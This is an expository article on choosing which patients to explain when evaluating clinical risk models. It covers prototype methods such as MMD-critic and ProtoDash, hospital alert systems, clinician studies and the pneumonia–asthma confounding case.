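Suppose a ward has 20 breathless patients: 9 with heart failure, 9 with pneumonia and 2 with pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lungs). The similarity between two patients is 1 if they have the same diagnosis and 0 otherwise.

Of the 400 ways to pair the patients, 81 + 81 + 4 = 166 match, so the first average is 0.415. If the prototypes are one patient with heart failure and one with pneumonia, 18 of the 40 patient–prototype pairs match, an average of 0.45. Two of the four pairs of prototypes match, an average of 0.5. The squared discrepancy is therefore 0.415 − 2 × 0.45 + 0.5 = 0.015.

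| Prototypes | Squared discrepancy |
|---|---|
| One heart failure | 0.515 |
| Two heart failure | 0.515 |
| One heart failure, one embolism | 0.365 |
| One heart failure, one pneumonia | 0.015 |

The greedy method reaches the last row in two steps. The witness function is then 9/20 − 1/2 = −0.05 for everyone with heart failure or pneumonia, and 2/20 − 0 = 0.10 for the two patients with embolism, so the criticism is one of those two. A viewer who can look at three patients therefore sees all three diagnoses. Three patients picked at random would include an embolism only 28% of the time.

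Adding more prototypes is a slower way to reach the small group. A third prototype makes the discrepancy worse whichever patient is chosen, because the two large groups were already in balance. The least bad choice is another patient with heart failure or pneumonia (0.071, against 0.082 for an embolism patient), and an embolism patient doesn't appear until the fifth prototype.

If asked for a second criticism, the software would pick someone with heart failure or pneumonia, who is identical to a prototype and therefore not an exception. It would pass over the other embolism patient because that patient is identical to the first, which makes the determinant zero and the variety bonus minus infinity. The patients with heart failure or pneumonia can still be picked because the absolute value of −0.05 is above zero. An evaluator who wants only under-represented patients could restrict the criticisms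 to positive values.

### Why a criticism need not be high-risk

The embolism patient is a criticism because there are only two such patients on the ward. The calculation doesn't use predicted risks or outcomes, so this patient might have a predicted risk of death of 0.04 that is about right, while the heart failure prototype might have the highest predicted risk or be a missed patient. *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021) classes MMD-critic as a "before the model" method because it analyses only the dataset.

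The word "criticism" makes the method easy to misunderstand. In a published review of *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize!* (2016) for the machine-learning conference NIPS, one reviewer described it as a way of finding examples where a model performs badly.

A case may also be unusual for reasons that have little to do with medicine. When Kim and colleagues ran the method on photographs of two dog breeds, the criticisms included a black-and-white picture, dogs in motion and dogs in costume. In hospital records, the equivalent might be a patient with half the laboratory tests missing or a weight in the wrong units. Such patients could be useful to an evaluator because models often have few similar cases to learn from, but someone still has to check whether the predictions for them are good.

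### The pilot study

Kim and colleagues tested people using photographs of animals. Each question showed six groups of related animals, such as red foxes and kit foxes, and asked participants which group the animal in a new photograph belonged to. The groups appeared in one of four ways: 100 photographs from each group, prototypes only, prototypes with criticisms, or a random sample. The last three had equal numbers of photographs, so including criticisms meant showing fewer prototypes.

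Four men each answered 21 questions, the first three for practice. The order of the displays varied between participants in case they improved as they went along.

| Display | Correct answers | Minutes per question |
|---|---|---|
| Prototypes and criticisms | 87.5% | 1.37 |
| Prototypes only | 75% | 1.04 |
| Large display | 56% | 1.86 |
| Random sample | 55% | 1.31 |

Guessing would score about 17%. People scored 20 points higher with the prototypes than with a random sample of the same size. They also scored higher with the prototypes than with the much larger display, perhaps because hundreds of photographs are too many to take in. Replacing some prototypes with criticisms raised the score by another 12.5 points, but people took about a third longer.

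These numbers are very small, as Jitkrittum also points out. Four people gave 72 scored answers, or about 18 per display if divided evenly, so the advantage of adding criticisms is roughly two answers. Kim and colleagues' slides list only three participants.

The comparison also lacked a control with randomly chosen criticisms, and one of the NIPS reviewers noted that participants might have done just as well with those. Another objected that the paper compared its method with other prototype methods but not with outlier methods. Kim and colleagues list the outlier comparison as future work. The study is weak evidence that lay people learn categories better from typical examples than from random ones. It doesn't test whether anyone understands a model better, because the participants were sorting animals and saw no predictions.

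### Choosing by attributions or predicted risk

MMD-critic can run on anything for which there is a measure of similarity, including the model's attributions. *Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019) gives two reasons for grouping patients by attributions. First, raw features have different units. If age is in years and lactate in millimoles per litre, a ten-year age gap counts for more than a dangerous difference in lactate. Second, raw data don't show which features matter for the outcome. SHAP values avoid both problems because they are all in the units of the model's output, and a feature the model ignores gets zero.

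Suppose a model bases its predicted risk of death mainly on high lactate for nine of the 20 patients, who have a mixture of the three diagnoses, and mainly on old age for another nine. For the last two, who both have pneumonia, the main attribution is to asthma, which lowers the predicted risk. Suppose also that the predicted risks are near 0.05 for nine patients, near 0.20 for another nine and near 0.90 for two. All three versions of the example have groups of 9, 9 and 2, so the arithmetic is the same, but the criticism is a different patient each time.

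| Basis of similarity | Large groups | Criticism |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | Heart failure; pneumonia | A patient with embolism |
| Attributions | High lactate; old age | A pneumonia patient whose asthma lowers the predicted risk |
| Predicted risk | Near 0.05; near 0.20 | A patient with a predicted risk near 0.90 |

If patients are compared by diagnosis, the two with asthma are ordinary pneumonia cases, and nothing about them would lead the method to pick them. If patients are compared by attributions, one of the two is the criticism, and the viewer may not see an embolism patient at all. Attributions are more useful to an evaluator looking for odd behaviour in the model, while someone who wants to know which patients the model will be used on needs the patient data.

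Predicted risk is the least informative basis of the three. Fan and colleagues' two patients with predictions of 76% and 75% are near-duplicates on this basis, although the reasons for their predictions were different. The criticism in the last row is a high-risk patient only because high predictions are rare on this ward. In an intensive care unit where most predictions are high, the criticism could well be the patient with the lowest prediction.

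There is some evidence that attributions reveal groups that raw data don't. Lundberg and colleagues studied a model of kidney failure with data on 3,939 patients over 10,745 visits. The attributions showed two main kinds of risk factor, one associated with blood creatinine and the other with urine protein. This pattern was not apparent in the raw data. *SHAP-Based Supervised Clustering for Sample Classification and the Generalized Waterfall Plot* (2025) describes clustering by SHAP values as a way to map the different reasons patients receive similar predictions.

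*A comparative analysis of machine learning models in SHAP analysis* (2026) found two clusters containing patients with Alzheimer's disease. In one, the average attribution towards Alzheimer's was 0.84 for the Mini-Mental State Examination (a short test of memory and thinking) and 0.58 for the Clinical Dementia Rating. In the other, the figures were 0.31 and 0.97. One prototype from each cluster would show a clinician that the model can reach the same prediction in two ways. Both scores measure impairment, however, and the attributions show only which one the model relied on more. They don't support the paper's suggestion that each cluster might benefit from treatments aimed at the abilities its dominant test measures.

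These studies grouped patients without MMD-critic, and none tested whether seeing a patient from each group helped anyone. If many patients are average on most features, the first prototype based on attributions could also be one of them, and its explanation would contain almost nothing.

Criticisms chosen by their attributions may tend to be high-risk patients in some models. In Lundberg and colleagues' mortality model, which used data on 14,407 people, the rare large attributions always raised the predicted risk. The researchers suggest that abnormal measurements can lead to early death in many ways, but that there are few ways to live abnormally long. A person with one of these rare attributions would be a natural criticism and would often have a high predicted risk. A rare effect that lowers predicted risk, such as the one for asthma, would be an exception.

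### ProtoDash and the size of each group

MMD-critic gives every prototype equal weight, so, like SP-LIME, it doesn't show how many patients each one represents. *Efficient Data Representation by Selecting Prototypes with Importance Weights* (Gurumoorthy, Dhurandhar and colleagues, 2017) describes ProtoDash, which calculates a separate weight for each prototype. The weights can't be negative, because a negative weight would make little sense for a patient presented as typical.

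At each step, ProtoDash evaluates the witness function with the current weights instead of equal ones. It adds the patient with the highest value, who is the most under-represented so far, and then recalculates all the weights. On the ward of 20, it first picks a patient with heart failure and one with pneumonia, each with a weight of 0.45. The witness function is then zero for both large groups and 0.10 for the embolism patients, so ProtoDash picks an embolism patient third, while MMD-critic picks one fifth. The final weights are 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10, so the three prototypes represent 9, 9 and 2 of the 20 patients. Gurumoorthy and colleagues treat the prototypes with the lowest weights as criticisms, so one procedure can produce both prototypes and criticisms.

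The weights match the group sizes so closely only because patients within a group are identical. If two different patients with heart failure had a similarity of 0.5, the first prototype from that group would get a weight of 0.25, which corresponds to 5 patients, although the group has 9. The software would have to add more prototypes from the same group to account for the others. A weight is therefore a rough guide to how common a type of patient is. A hospital that wants to display a number would do better to assign every patient to the nearest prototype and count the patients assigned to each.

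Using weights also removes the strict conditions on the kernel. The score no longer has diminishing returns in the full sense, but Gurumoorthy and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee that holds for a much wider range of kernels.

Their health experiment used 40 questionnaires from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), on subjects such as diet, depression, income and early childhood, all answered by the same 5,924 people in 2013–2014. A public health expert wanted to know which questionnaires mattered most, so that the agency might send out fewer, and which ones could stand in for others. For each questionnaire, ProtoDash picked ten people whose answers were typical. The researchers then measured how well those ten people represented everyone's answers to each of the other 39 questionnaires, and ranked the questionnaires by the average result.

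The expert separately listed the ten questionnaires he thought most important. The top tens from ProtoDash and a slower version of it overlapped with his list more than those from the rival methods. The ten people chosen from the early childhood questionnaire best represented the answers on income, ahead of those chosen from the occupation questionnaire. Gurumoorthy and colleagues take this as a sign that early childhood affects income and cite a study on social mobility in support, but a similarity between two sets of answers can't establish a cause.

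This is modest evidence for the method and little evidence about showing patients to clinicians, because it measures agreement with one expert about questionnaires and doesn't test whether anyone could learn from the ten people. The most relevant finding for a hospital is that prototypes from one dataset can represent another. An evaluator could use this to pick patients from the hospital's own records who best represent those at the hospital where the developers trained the model.

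### Compress then explain

A small representative sample can also be useful when nobody will look at the patients in it. SHAP needs a set of background patients to estimate what the model would predict if some features were unknown, and software usually draws that set at random. In *Efficient and Accurate Explanation Estimation with Distribution Compression*, Baniecki, Casalicchio and colleagues (2024) propose to "compress then explain" by choosing a background set whose MMD from the full dataset is low, then calculating the explanations as usual. They prove that the error in the model's average prediction with features missing is at most a constant times the MMD.

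In tests on more than 50 datasets, this method often matched the accuracy of random sampling with a half to a third as many patients. The compressed sample contains about √n of the n patients. For the 32,642 Michigan encounters, that would be about 181, which is easy for a computer to process but far more than any clinician would read. A sample that is good for calculating averages isn't necessarily interesting, and the tests did not examine which patients are best for teaching people.

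### Evidence from clinicians

Prototypes are popular in medical imaging, but they usually serve a different purpose there. They are reference patterns inside the model, which compares each new image with them to reach a prediction. In *Deep Prototype Learning*, Le, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) found 486 studies that used such prototypes, 401 of them published since the start of 2024. They closely analysed 101 of the studies, chosen largely for new methods. Only 26 of these offered explicit explanations based on similar cases or parts of images, and only four of those 26 tested whether the explanations were faithful, meaning that they reflected how the model had reached its prediction. Le and colleagues excluded studies that used only tables of patient records, so the survey doesn't cover the kind of data most clinical prediction models use.

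Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, measured how such explanations affect clinicians. Nine sonographers and one obstetric registrar estimated fetal age from ultrasound images, 65 in each of three stages. They worked unaided in the first stage and saw a model's estimate in the second. In the third, they also saw an explanation that compared parts of the image with parts of images from the training data.

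| Stage | Average error |
|---|---|
| Clinician alone | 23.5 days |
| With the model's estimate | 15.7 days |
| With the estimate and explanation | 14.3 days |

The model's estimates clearly helped. The small further improvement with explanations could be due to chance (p = 0.6), and some of it could be due to practice, since the explanations always came last. The model alone had an average error of 9.4 days, so the clinicians would have been more accurate if they had always accepted its estimates. They may have been unusually willing to take advice, because sonographers normally measure the fetus rather than judge its age by eye.

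The effect of explanations varied widely between clinicians. Some made bigger errors with explanations than without. One clinician's agreement with the model rose from 49% to 98%, while another's fell from 97% to 69%. Those who said the explanations were helpful tended to have improved, but nothing the researchers knew beforehand, such as age or experience, predicted who would improve. Explanations made the clinicians slightly more confident without significantly changing their trust in the model or how much they relied on it. By the end of the study, they were less comfortable with the idea of using such a model in their own work than at the start.

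This study used prototypes to explain a given prediction, not to choose which patients to explain. The results give reason to doubt that typical examples always help clinicians, but they can't show whether a clinician would learn more about a model from typical patients than from high-risk ones or a set chosen specifically to teach.

In *Informing Clinical Assessment by Contextualizing Post-Hoc Explanations of Risk Prediction Models* (2023), Chari, Acharya and colleagues study a model that predicts whether someone with newly diagnosed type 2 diabetes will develop chronic kidney disease within a year. Because clinicians had little time, the researchers used ProtoDash to choose which patients to explain, picking 20 who were representative of the patients in their data whom the model scored as high-risk. Four clinicians then each reviewed three of these patients, with SHAP explanations and relevant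 passages from treatment guidelines on the screen.

Chari and colleagues combined both approaches by first limiting the choice to high-risk patients and then looking for typical ones among them. This avoids showing clinicians a series of near-identical cases, but it can't show how the model handles patients with a low predicted risk. Some of the variety was also lost because each clinician saw only three patients, drawn at random from the 20. Fifteen of the 20 had developed diabetes at 55 or older, so a clinician had about a 40% chance of seeing only patients from that group. The study set out to test the guideline passages, which the clinicians found valuable. It did not compare the 20 patients with any other selection.

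## Hospital alerts: explaining only the patients flagged as high-risk

Chari and colleagues picked their high-risk patients from old records, without time pressure. On a hospital ward, software makes a similar selection continuously, recalculating each patient's predicted risk and alerting staff when it crosses a threshold. If only these alerts include explanations, staff will form their idea of the model from flagged patients alone.

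### Alert rules

The simplest rule, flagging everyone whose predicted risk is above a fixed level, produces many alerts about patients whom staff already know to be very ill, since many people are in hospital because their risk is high. Hardt, Rajkomar and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining an increase in predicted risk for clinical alerts*, therefore flag patients whose risk has risen. Their model predicts death during the hospital stay. The software takes the predicted risk 12 hours after admission, by which time the researchers assume the doctor has finished rounds, and compares it with a new estimate every two hours until the evening handover. It sends an alert if the new estimate is at least 1.5 times the 12-hour one and is at least 0.2.

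*Patient Outcome Predictions Improve Operations at a Large Hospital Network* (Na, Villalobos Carballo and colleagues, 2023) describes a looser rule for a network of seven hospitals in Connecticut. A red alert appears if the predicted risk of dying or leaving for a hospice reaches 0.2 or has risen by 0.1 since the day before. The two rules give different results for three of these five invented patients.

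| Earlier risk | Risk now | Hardt and colleagues' rule | Na and colleagues' rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.15 | No alert | No alert |
| 0.04 | 0.16 | No alert | Alert |
| 0.14 | 0.21 | Alert | Alert |
| 0.30 | 0.30 | No alert | Alert |
| 0.70 | 0.95 | No alert | Alert |

Under Hardt and colleagues' rule, a patient whose risk at rounds is above about 0.67 cannot set off an alert, because 1.5 times that risk is more than 1. The rule assumes that the doctor already knows about such patients.

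Doctors in the Connecticut network also preferred to hear about rises in risk. They found it more useful to learn that a young patient's risk had gone up than that an 80-year-old's was still high, which they would usually have expected.

### Explaining a rise in risk

An explanation of why a patient's risk is high may not explain why it went up. Na and colleagues show a patient whose predicted risk of death jumped from 1.9% to 23.8% overnight. The SHAP plot for that day starts from the average prediction of 7% and adds 6 percentage points for age and 5 for a high falls assessment score. Age helps explain why this patient's risk is above average, but not why it rose overnight. Some smaller contributions, such as agitation and several recent requests for specialist advice, look more like things that had changed. The patient went home four days later, so the alert was a false alarm as a prediction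 of death, although Na and colleagues present it as a correct warning that the patient was getting worse.

Hardt and colleagues designed their explanations to cover only the rise in predicted risk since rounds. Their best method, temporal integrated gradients, compares the patient's record with a copy in which the software has replaced each test result since rounds with the last value from before rounds. The software then moves the results gradually from the old values to the real ones and measures how sensitive the predicted risk is to each result at each step. A result's attribution is the average sensitivity multiplied by the change in its value, so a heart rate that was high at rounds and hasn't changed gets zero.

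The gradual movement matters because predicted risk may change sharply around some values and hardly at all around others. Suppose a patient's temperature was 98°F at rounds and is now 102°F. A small change from 102°F might barely change the predicted risk, so a method that used only the current value would give temperature a small attribution. But the path from 98°F to 102°F crosses the fever threshold of 100.4°F, where the risk may climb steeply.

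The explanation lists the three results with the highest attributions. Hardt and colleagues allowed only about 40 familiar measurements, mostly vital signs and laboratory tests. They left out drugs because a drug such as a vasopressor can accompany high risk without causing it.

One intensive care doctor and two medical students rated the explanations for 40 alerts, all for patients with at least 40 new events since rounds. The raters had the patient's chart up to rounds and judged whether each new result showed that the patient had got worse. They accepted 57% of the results picked by temporal integrated gradients and 24% of results picked at random. A much simpler method, based on how often patients with a given result die, had 52% of its picks accepted, and the two methods' uncertainty intervals overlap almost completely.

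In one case of suspected sepsis, the simpler method picked a temperature of 102.8°F, low urine output and an oxygen level of 100%. The raters rejected the oxygen level, which had not changed. Hardt and colleagues suspect that the method picked it because patients on ventilators often have very high oxygen levels. Temporal integrated gradients picked low urine output and two blood pressure readings, 55 and 74. Neither reading was alarming by itself, but they had fallen from 72 and 95, and the raters accepted all three results. The patient's predicted risk had risen from 62.3% to 86.2%, which is only a 1.4-fold rise and would not meet the alert rule. These risk figures may come from one of the models used for the explanations rather than the separate model that sent the alerts.

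Using one model for the alerts and another for the explanations is a weakness, because the explanation may not give the real reasons for the alert. The ratings also don't measure whether the explanations help anyone make better decisions. Hardt and colleagues left the question of whether they help doctors recognize false alarms for later work. All the rated patients were flagged, so the study is evidence about which facts to show for a flagged patient, but not about whether flagged patients are the right ones to explain.

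### Who gets an alert and who gets an explanation

Hospitals don't always send explanations with their alerts. *From compute to care* (Pou-Prom, Murray and colleagues, 2022) describes CHARTwatch, an early warning system on the general medicine ward of St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto. Every hour it sorts about 84 patients into high, medium and low risk of dying or needing intensive care. When a patient enters the high-risk group, the doctors and the nurse in charge get a phone message with the patient's name, a warning of a high risk of death or transfer to intensive care, and a link to a description of the care protocol. The message doesn't give reasons for the warning, and the paper doesn't describe any other screen that does.

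CHARTwatch shows every patient's risk group, both in the tool that doctors use for handovers and in an email to the charge nurses twice a day. The alerts, which averaged 2.6 a day, are more selective. After one alert, a patient can't set off another for 48 hours, and then only after leaving the high-risk group and returning to it. Patients who have just come from intensive care set off no alerts for 24 hours, because a specialist team is already following them. In 2022 the hospital also began silencing a patient's alerts after the fifth, because a few patients were setting off so many. The alerts therefore favour patients whose high risk the staff may not already know about.

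The Connecticut network produces a SHAP plot for every patient's predictions every day. Clinicians can open the plot by clicking a predicted probability, whether or not the patient has an alert.

| System | Patients with an alert | Patients with a visible risk | Patients with an explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardt and colleagues' prototype | Those whose risk rises enough | Not specified | Those with an alert |
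| CHARTwatch | Those entering the high-risk group | All, as high, medium or low | None |
| Na and colleagues' software | Those with a high or rising risk | All, as a probability | All, on a click |

When every patient has an explanation, the clinician chooses which ones to open. Na and colleagues added the coloured alerts because staff could not read hundreds of probabilities a day. The same staff are unlikely to open hundreds of plots, so the red alerts probably still guide many of their clicks. Na and colleagues estimate that the software shortened hospital stays by 0.67 days on average, but this is the effect of the whole tool, including its predictions of who could go home, so we can't tell from it which explanations were useful.

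### What clinicians say they want explained

Tonekaboni and colleagues interviewed clinicians about alerts they would not expect. Intensive care clinicians imagined an alarm for imminent cardiac arrest in a patient they weren't worried about, and emergency clinicians imagined a patient who looked well but whom the model ranked as high-risk. The intensive care clinicians wanted to see the features behind the score and what had changed in the patient's condition. The emergency clinicians wanted help directing their attention, because they are often busy and have incomplete information.

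Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive care units. Six of the 14 said the need for an explanation depends on how complex the patient or decision is. For example, an explanation would help with a difficult diagnosis but matter less when allocating a bed. The researchers conclude that less experienced staff would use explanations more, while senior staff would mostly look at them when the model's output was unexpected or contained new information, although only two participants linked the need for explanations to experience.

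Several participants cared more about whether a prediction was accurate than about its explanation. One senior nurse would take an alert seriously even if its explanation wasn't very good, and then examine the patient to find the problem. Rahman and colleagues also showed participants pairs of conflicting explanations for the same prediction. The conflicts didn't bother participants much as long as the prediction was right, though some thought ambiguous factors could cause confusion.

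Together, the interviews suggest explaining the patients about whom the model and the clinician disagree, and these patients need not be high-risk. A nurse may be worried about a patient with a low score and want to know why the score is low. An alert system gives no explanation in that case because it has sent no alert. The interviews did not cover that case either, since both of Tonekaboni and colleagues' scenarios involved a high score, and both of Rahman and colleagues' involved a correct prediction that the patient would deteriorate.

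Software could find some of these disagreements automatically. Doctors in the Connecticut network enter an expected discharge date for each patient, and the software can display it beside the model's prediction. At the main hospital, 50% of the patients whom doctors expected to leave within 48 hours did so. When the model agreed with the doctors, 72% did, so the patients on whom they disagreed were worth reviewing again. There is no equivalent record of which patients doctors expect to get worse, and a hospital would need one before it could use disagreement to decide which deterioration risks to explain.

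### A ward with 1,000 patients

The case for flagging is that staff have little time and some patients need help now. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients, of whom 50 will deteriorate. Its model flags 100 patients, including 30 of the 50 who will deteriorate.

| | Deteriorate | Don't deteriorate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 880 | 900 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

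The example is invented, but CHARTwatch performs similarly. About 26% of the patients it flagged as high-risk died or went to intensive care, compared with 30% in the example. It flagged 56.5% of all the patients who died or went to intensive care, compared with 60% in the example.

A doctor with time to examine ten patients would expect to find three who are about to deteriorate among ten flagged patients, but only 0.5 among ten chosen at random from the whole hospital. Flagging is clearly better than a representative sample for deciding whom to treat.

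The benefit depends on keeping the number of alerts down. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* (Amusa, Okunola and colleagues, 2026) reviews an early warning score at two Duke University hospitals that produced 175,357 alerts. Nurses ignored 86% of them, and the system had no clear effect on deaths or transfers to intensive care. A sepsis model at the University of California, San Diego, sent each nurse fewer than two alerts a month, and nurses usually accepted them. Deaths from sepsis fell by 1.9 percentage points after it was introduced, though a before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes.

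Clinicians differ in how many false alarms they will accept. Those who advised on CHARTwatch wanted no more than about two for each correct alert. The Connecticut doctors cared more about catching patients who might die, and accepted a threshold at which a little over half the red alerts were wrong and 70.5% of the patients who died had an alert.

A clinician who follows up all 100 flagged patients will learn that 30% of the alerts were right. They won't learn how many other patients the model missed, because two hospitals could have the same 100 flagged patients but very different numbers of missed ones.

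| Patients who deteriorate | Correct flags | False alarms | Missed patients | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30 | 70 | 0 | 100% |
| 50 | 30 | 70 | 20 | 60% |
| 300 | 30 | 70 | 270 | 10% |

Clinicians also look after unflagged patients and will notice when one suddenly needs intensive care. But each clinician sees only a few such cases, and if explanations come only with alerts, they won't see why the model gave those patients low scores.

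A random sample of 100 patients would contain on average 3 correct flags, 7 false alarms, 2 missed patients and 88 patients correctly left unflagged. The sample would represent the whole hospital, but 100 explanations are far more than most people will read. Sampling only from the unflagged patients doesn't help much. A sample of ten would include a missed patient only about 20% of the time, and a sample of 31 about half the time.

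Reviewers can find missed patients more efficiently by starting with the medium-risk group, just below the high-risk threshold. In CHARTwatch's first 19 months, 41.9% of the patients who died or went to intensive care had reached the medium-risk group but never the high-risk group, and only 1.6% had stayed in the low-risk group throughout. The few from the low-risk group may be more instructive, though, because the model rated their risk even lower.

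Once the outcomes are known, the hospital no longer needs to search for the 20 missed patients and can list them and explain as many as reviewers have time for. A review of ten patients might include four missed patients, three false alarms and three correct flags. The reviewers would also need the full table, or they might conclude from this sample that the model misses more patients than it catches.

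### Whether alerts make staff overlook other patients

Flagging could also affect the care of patients who are not flagged. Blythe, Parsons and colleagues (2024), in *Prioritising deteriorating patients using time-to-event analysis*, suggest that busy clinicians may become conditioned to respond to alerts and, potentially, to play down the risk of patients without one. This is plausible, but they didn't measure it. They modelled deaths in five Australian hospitals using 150,342 admissions, and they base the suggestion on an earlier paper about how clinicians would like such models to work.

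The Duke results are only indirect evidence. Nurses who ignore 86% of alerts don't seem to trust the system much, but they could still be reassured when a patient has no alert. The lack of a clear effect on deaths and transfers makes a large overall harm less likely, but a small benefit to flagged patients could hide a small harm to unflagged ones.

Unflagged patients might also get worse care even if no one misjudges their risk. The charge nurses who receive CHARTwatch's emails try to assign more experienced nurses to the high-risk patients, which presumably leaves less experienced nurses with more of the others. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions*, a review of research related to nursing, also notes that nurses used CHARTwatch's risk information to assign patients. This is a sensible use of scarce skill if the risk groups are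 right, but it could harm high-risk patients the model misses. Pou-Prom and colleagues found that the share of alerts followed by the recommended vital-sign checks rose from 65% to 74%, but they report no such figures for patients without an alert. To test whether unflagged patients get less attention, a hospital could compare how often staff check patients just below the alert threshold before and after the alerts begin.

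Blythe and colleagues propose ranking patients by predicted risk instead of flagging those above a threshold. The idea came from junior doctors on night shifts, who received constant alerts and struggled to decide whom to see first. With a ranking, they would start at the top and see as many patients as time allowed, and a patient just below the old threshold would be next on the list. Blythe and colleagues argue that this removes the burden of false alarms entirely. That seems too strong, because visiting a highly ranked patient who turns out to be fine still takes time. In the invented hospital, a team with time for 100 patients would see the same 100 as before. Ranking makes the cut-off more flexible, but the patients with the lowest scores are still seen last.

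### The pneumonia patients with asthma

A model can have a serious fault that affects the patients it scores lowest. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a mid-1990s project that used machine learning to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that high-risk patients could be admitted to hospital and low-risk patients treated at home. Neural networks gave the most accurate predictions. The researchers also trained a less accurate system that produced rules people could read, and one of its rules was that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying.

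In *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana (2017) recalls that the researchers asked the project's doctors about a rule linking asthma to a lower risk of death from pneumonia. The doctors considered asthma a serious risk factor for people with pneumonia, but they said the pattern was probably real. Hospitals usually admitted these patients at once, often straight to intensive care. People with asthma may also pay more attention to their breathing and seek help sooner. They received such fast and intensive treatment that they died less often than other pneumonia patients.

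The rule was therefore accurate for patients who received the usual care. But the project's purpose was to use the predictions to decide who should receive that care, and asthma patients with a low predicted risk might have been sent home. Testing the model on more patients from the same hospitals would not have revealed the problem, because the asthma patients among them had also received the intensive treatment.

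The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern, though they couldn't read the networks to check. They knew several ways to correct it, such as retraining without the asthma patients, but they worried that there might be similar patterns they didn't know about. Pregnant women with pneumonia, for instance, might also receive especially intensive care and so appear to be at low risk. The researchers therefore chose logistic regression over the neural networks because it is a simpler method that gives each feature a single weight. The logistic regression model had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but they could see the weight and change it.

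### Why flagged patients would tend to hide the asthma effect

Nobody tested whether doctors who saw only flagged patients would have missed the problem, but there is good reason to expect it. Suppose an alert goes out at a predicted risk of 0.2, and asthma multiplies the predicted odds of death (the chance of dying divided by the chance of surviving) by 0.6. A patient without asthma who has a risk of 0.25 would be flagged, but an otherwise identical patient with asthma would have a risk of about 0.17 and would not be. The asthma effect, which an evaluator needs to see, would keep that patient off the list, much as patient F's low score put F at the bottom in the six-patient example.

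Some patients with asthma would be ill enough to be flagged anyway. A full SHAP plot would then show asthma lowering their risk, alongside larger contributions that raised it. A short list of the factors that raised the risk would omit asthma. So would an explanation of why the risk rose between morning rounds and the evening, since a history of asthma doesn't change in that time.

Selecting missed patients wouldn't reliably find the problem either. Most asthma patients with low scores survived, so their predictions would count as correct. Similarly, once a hospital starts using alerts, a flagged patient whom staff treat successfully may go into the records as a false alarm. Pou-Prom and colleagues warn that retraining a model on such records could make it worse, and are considering ways to ensure it still learns from high-risk patients who did well.

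### Reading the whole model

Two decades after the original project, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of its datasets with a more accurate kind of readable model. The data covered 14,199 pneumonia patients, of whom 1,542 died, and included 46 features. The model has the form

log-odds of death = constant + f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + … + terms for pairs of features

where the log-odds is the logarithm of the odds. Each f is a curve that shows how much a feature adds to or subtracts from the risk at each of its values. The model has 46 such curves and 10 terms for pairs of features, which appear as coloured maps. A patient's prediction is simply the sum of their values from these 56 graphs, converted to a probability.

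This readability did not reduce accuracy. Given a random patient who died and a random patient who survived, the model gave the higher risk to the one who died about 86% of the time, compared with 85% for random forests and 84% for logistic regression.

The asthma graph shows that asthma lowers predicted risk, and it applies to every patient in the data. A doctor can learn this without seeing a patient with asthma, so nobody has to choose which of the 14,199 patients to show. The doctor has to look through 56 graphs instead. The researchers can also easily correct the model by setting the asthma term to zero or redrawing it so that asthma raises the risk. Caruana warns that deleting asthma from the data before training would not solve the problem, presumably because the model could pick up some of the same pattern from related features such as wheezing.

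The graphs also revealed patterns that the old rules had not. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain both appeared to lower the risk of death, and Caruana's later account adds heart disease. He and his colleagues suspect the same cause, that these patients receive earlier and more intensive care. The heart rate graph exposed an oddity in the records, which listed a heart rate of 0 for 91% of patients, meaning that it was normal or that nobody had measured it.

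Even with a readable model, someone has to recognize the fault. The asthma effect was easy to question because it contradicted what every doctor knew, but a plausible effect of the same kind might go unnoticed. Two models can also learn different patterns from the same data, so reading one doesn't prove what the other has learned. Reading the old rules would not have alerted the researchers to the chest pain pattern, even if the neural networks had learned it too.

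When nobody can read a model directly, a summary of its attributions across all patients is a partial substitute. Na and colleagues reviewed such summaries with doctors and found that their model relied heavily on red cell distribution width, a measure of how much red blood cells vary in size. The doctors hadn't been using it to judge a patient's risk of death, but they agreed to start after the team found published studies that supported it. Hardt and colleagues had deliberately left the same measure out of their alert explanations because doctors don't understand it well. Leaving it out is reasonable when a doctor has to respond quickly, but it would have hidden an important part of the model from anyone trying to evaluate it. The summaries cover only the 30 most important features, so they might omit a condition as uncommon as asthma.

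## Research papers: the one or two patients chosen for a figure

Papers that introduce a clinical prediction model often include a figure that explains its predictions for one or two patients. The researchers choose these patients from old records with known outcomes, so they could show a patient the model missed or a false alarm as easily as a patient it flagged correctly. The choice matters because many readers will never see an explanation for any other patient.

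### How some papers chose

In *Prediction of hypertension and restenosis under guideline-directed management in aortic coarctation*, Fierley, Versnjak and colleagues (2026) built models for people with a narrowing of the aorta, the main artery from the heart. One model predicts who will need surgery because the narrowing has returned. They illustrate it with two patients, a 14-year-old boy with a predicted risk of 98.2% and an 11-year-old boy with 0.0%. They don't explain why they chose these two or report whether either had the surgery.

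Two other papers call a patient with a very high prediction "representative". Fan and colleagues use the word for the surgical patient with a prediction of 0.96. Gao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Non-invasive prediction of detrusor underactivity in benign prostatic hyperplasia*, predict which men with an enlarged prostate also have a weak bladder muscle, which makes prostate surgery less likely to help. Their "representative high-risk patient" has a predicted risk of 0.97. They also show a man the model correctly rated as low risk (0.10) and a man whose weak bladder muscle it missed (0.28).

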